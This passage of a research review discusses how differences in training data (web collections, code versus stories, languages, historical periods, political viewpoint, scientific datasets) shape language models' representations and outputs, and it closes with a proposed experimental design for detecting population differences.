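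Differences between the collections also appeared in models with 3.36 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu gave the highest accuracy on four knowledge-heavy tests, while DCLM and C4 each led on two others. On all eight tests, the collections ranked in the same order as they did by unigram cross-entropy. Nearly every word in the tests occurred in all three collections, so the collections differed in how often they used those words rather than in which ones they lacked. The larger models had both more parameters and more training text than the small ones, so these results can't show how the gap changes with the amount of text alone.

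Kim and colleagues also created different populations from a single collection. They ranked DCLM's documents by how well their words matched seven tests, then trained models on 70 billion tokens from the best-matching 20, 40, 60 or 80%, or from the whole collection. Accuracy on the seven tests rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 percentage points per bit of unigram cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. Selecting documents by their words may also change the mix of subjects and styles, so word frequency isn't necessarily the cause. The study measured only accuracy, not hidden states.

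In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) trained separate BERT models on seven corpora, including film reviews, tweets, news and medical abstracts, and tested how easily simple classifiers could use each model's sentence representations. When the corpus matched the task, the representations were usually about as useful as those of standard BERT. Standard BERT had learned from about 3.3 billion words, while the film-review corpus had only 18 million. The main exception was a corpus of short questions with 56,000 words. When the corpus and the task came from different domains, the results were mixed.

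Training on a specialised corpus can therefore produce useful representations for that domain. But Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni didn't compare the seven models' hidden states with one another.

### English stories and computer code

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, compared the geometry of the models' representations. He trained five models of the smallest GPT-2 size on each of five corpora: TinyStories, Python files, C functions, and the same C functions converted into assembly language and into machine code. All 25 models used the same tokenizer and training recipe. He then measured linear CKA on English sentences from a brain-imaging study.

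The table gives CKA averaged over the last eight of the 12 blocks. The figure for stories and code is calculated from the reported difference between this pair's agreement and the story models' agreement with each other.

| Corpora compared | Agreement between seeds within each corpus | Agreement between the corpora |
|---|---|---|
| C and assembly | 0.81 and 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Python and C | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.50 |
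| Python and machine code | 0.71 and 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Stories and the four code corpora | 0.90 and 0.77 on average | about 0.51 |

In every row, models trained on different corpora agreed less than models that differed only in their seed. This is the most direct evidence from language models that a different training population changes the geometry of the representations. C and assembly were the most similar pair of code corpora, perhaps because they contain the same functions in different notation. But machine code also contains those functions, so shared content can't explain the whole pattern.

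The test sentences probably exaggerate some of the differences because they are English prose, which is familiar to the story models but largely unfamiliar to the code models. Parra didn't repeat the comparison on code. Training was also uneven, with 6.8 passes through the Python corpus but only about a third of the assembly corpus covered. Changing the domain also changes the tasks a model has to learn, which separately caused divergence in experiments by Li and colleagues.

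High agreement didn't always mean that models had learned a detailed representation. The machine-code models agreed closely across seeds, at 0.86, although their hidden states for English varied mainly in about three directions, compared with up to about 26 for the story models. Networks with random weights reached 0.67, higher than the agreement between the Python and C models.

### Traces of an earlier language

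A model's representations can keep a trace of one training population even after training has moved to another. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this in speech recognition models with about 109 million parameters. They trained a model on recordings in one language, such as German, then switched abruptly to another, such as French, to imitate the experience of children who lose contact with their first language after international adoption.

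The switched models quickly lost their ability in German. By the end, they predicted French with 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for models trained only on French. To compare the models' hidden states on German recordings, the researchers computed how similar each model's hidden states were for every pair of recordings, then measured how closely these similarities matched between models. Pairs of models trained on the same language with different seeds gave an upper baseline, and pairs trained on different languages gave a lower one.

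In the first four of the 12 encoder layers, the switched models remained slightly more similar to German models than French-only models were. This trace averaged 8.3% on a scale set by the two baselines (95% confidence interval 2.9–13.7%). Later layers showed almost no trace. Models that had started with English instead of German had a trace of 6.3%, so much of the effect may come from sounds that Germanic languages share. Similarly, monolingual text models match more closely when their languages are related.

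A relearning test separated the effect of earlier training on German from that of earlier training on a related language, English. When the researchers trained the models on German, those that had started with German reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models and 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the early layers with those of a French-only model.

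Equally accurate models can therefore still differ in their representations because of earlier training. The difference was small, though, and the later population determined most of the geometry. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate high after the switch so that a falling rate couldn't by itself preserve the trace of the earlier population. They studied only speech models, whose early layers process sound and have no close equivalent in text models.

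### Different judgements of the same people

Populations can also differ in viewpoint. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 chat models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, each model rated how favourable its own description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers asked for descriptions first because models often give inconsistent answers when questioned directly about their opinions.

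The researchers labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag. The ratings differed by prompt language and by the region where the model was built. Models from American companies, prompted in English, rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably.

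The researchers checked that the descriptions generally matched the person's Wikipedia summary, so these differences reflect the content of the descriptions rather than missing information about the person. But they can't be attributed to the pretraining text alone, because developers also tune chat models, write instructions for them and filter their answers. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so differences in how the models use the rating scale may contribute.

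A single model can assess the same person differently in Arabic and in English, even though its weights are the same. Different viewpoints therefore don't require separately trained representations, since one model can learn both and express either one depending on the context. Buyl and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so it remains unknown whether models with opposing assessments also place political figures near different neighbours in their hidden states.

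A controlled test would be to train base models on newspapers that cover the same events from opposing viewpoints. If the sampling argument is right, the models' representations of contested figures should continue to differ as the amount of text grows, while their representations of uncontested subjects should become more alike.

### Models that stop at a given year

Researchers have trained many models only on text written before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which adds Polish models of this kind, describes several English families. For example, TiMaGPT has cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. Researchers use some of these models to study forecasting, where text from after the cutoff would reveal the answer.

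*Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided books from Project Gutenberg into five periods between 1750 and 1940 and trained models on 10 million tokens from each, with three seeds per period. It then measured every model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on unseen text from all five periods. Each model had its lowest perplexity on text from its own period, and perplexity rose steadily as the text got earlier or later than that.

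After the researchers adjusted for overall differences in perplexity, similar words within a sentence were hard for the models to predict, except for words characteristic of one period. For example, in a sentence about a conversation "in the station at fort wayne", the word "station" was easier to predict for models trained on text from after the spread of railways. This fits the expectation that a change in population affects some contexts much more than others.

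Adapting a modern model to old text separated the periods less than training from scratch did. Fittschen and colleagues adapted Llama 3 8B to each period and tested whether it could complete sentences that used later meanings of words. The version adapted to 1750–1820 ranked "pound" first for a sentence that used its car-related sense, while the model trained from scratch on the same period ranked it very low. As with the speech models, later training didn't fully remove what the model had learned earlier. Underwood (2025) tentatively concluded in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that reliably simulating past viewpoints may require pretraining on text from the period.

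Two larger models, which share an architecture and have 13 billion parameters each, allow a closer comparison. Talkie-1930 learned from text written before 1931, and talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base* learned from 260 billion tokens of modern web text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scored both on questions about English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, based on which of several answers each model assigned the highest probability.

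| Type of question | Text before 1931 | Modern web text |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing passages | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing from a specified perspective | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Each question had three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would usually score between 12.5% and 25%. The web model did no better than that on missing passages. Another modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 8.6%, which suggests that it was biased toward the wrong answers. Many of those answers were in modern language, so style probably accounts for part of the gap.

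The training data of talkie, the historical model, may also include some of the books the questions are based on. Underwood and colleagues checked for memorisation in four modern models, but not in talkie. The historical model's advantage is also specific to old text, since it did worse than its twin on standard modern benchmarks, according to *Introducing talkie*. Talkie's developers also scored the models without anachronistic questions, which helps separate missing knowledge from weaker general ability.

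All these comparisons measure outputs, so none shows whether models from different periods have different geometry. The matched talkie models and the yearly ChronoGPT versions would make that fairly easy to study. Researchers could fit a rotation on sentences about unchanging subjects, such as weather or family, then test it on words whose meaning changed and on inventions made after the cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,344 events to test what a model with a 1913 cutoff has and hasn't learned, and such a list could also supply test items for the geometry.

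### Scientific models on unfamiliar matter

Scientific models offer more evidence about what happens to geometry when inputs lie outside a model's training population. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Many of these models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The researchers recorded each model's last hidden layer on the same structures and measured agreement in several ways, including a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

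On materials like those in their training data, models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model. Weak models differed from the best model and from one another. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, a model with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset was more similar to a model with a different architecture trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on other data.

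Shared data could explain part of the apparent convergence. The test materials came from OMat24, and the best model had also trained on that dataset. Other models trained on OMat24 should therefore predict the test energies better and resemble the best model more closely. But shared data can't explain the whole trend, because similarity also grew with size among models with the same design and training data.

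The MACE-OFF models predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented the molecules differently from the other strong models. They had trained on a separate dataset of molecules, while most of the others had trained on materials. We would expect this if models trained on different populations can learn different representations that work equally well on a narrow test.

On molecules unlike those in their training data, almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a low-information representation. For instance, a model might encode which elements a molecule contains but not how its atoms are arranged. The models now grouped by architecture instead of by training data, perhaps because architecture determines what is left in the representations when learned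 knowledge doesn't apply.

The result depends on how agreement is measured. Models agreed less on near neighbours for the unfamiliar molecules than for the familiar materials, but more on the overall arrangement. Models can share a crude arrangement without sharing anything they learned from their data, which helps to reconcile the result with *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). That paper argues that inputs far outside the training distribution should produce hardly any non-trivial alignment.

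More recent work suggests that models of atoms also share learned structure. *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, from Imperial College London, describes how researchers used a set of reference atomic environments to map seven leading models into one space. The mapped representations preserved chemical relationships such as trends across the periodic table. Models trained differently can therefore have similarly arranged representations after mapping and still differ on inputs that only some of them have seen.

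### Why a random split can hide the difference

Suppose a text collection contains equal amounts of a general and a business newspaper. A random split puts half of each newspaper's text in each part. Two models trained on these parts should both learn that "bank" follows "the" about 5% of the time, although the true figure is 2% for one newspaper and 8% for the other. The models would agree closely even though the newspapers differ. If each newspaper is instead put in its own part, the models' estimates should differ by about 6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast with images, where models agreed less after a deliberately mismatched split.

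Before training any language model, researchers can use little compute to test whether two parts of a dataset come from different populations. They train a simple classifier to tell which part a document belongs to, then test it on new documents. If the parts are equal in size and were split at random, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it does much better, the populations differ. This doesn't show that language models trained on them will learn different representations, because the classifier may rely on something minor, such as a newspaper's name at the top of every page.

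The main test needs two separate random samples from each source and several seeds for each sample. With three seeds, that makes 12 models. As in the proposed experiment with two halves of one corpus, let V_seed and V_data be the variances due to the seed and to the sample of documents, and assume for simplicity that they are the same for both sources. For a single output, such as a token's probability, the expected squared difference between models trained on different sources is

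2V_seed + 2V_data + (μ_A − μ_B)²

where μ_A and μ_B are the average outputs of models trained on each source. Subtracting the difference between models trained on separate samples of one source leaves only the last term. Repeating the test with more text gives a further check, since V_data should shrink while the squared gap between the populations should approach a fixed value.

A difference between a model trained on one general newspaper and a model trained on one business newspaper may also come from peculiarities of those two publications. To learn whether the type of newspaper matters, the experimenter needs several of each type. Every model should use the same tokenizer and train on the same amount of text, so that these choices don't create differences too.

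Measured similarity also depends on the test sentences. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* measured CKA between 23 language models on encyclopedia text, two sets of mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness. The scores from encyclopedia text agreed relatively weakly with those from one of the mathematics sets about which models were similar. A test for a population difference should therefore include text from each source and from a third source that neither model has seen. It should also report separate scores for shared vocabulary, disputed subjects and topics missing from one source, because an average over all sentences could hide a large change in a few of them.
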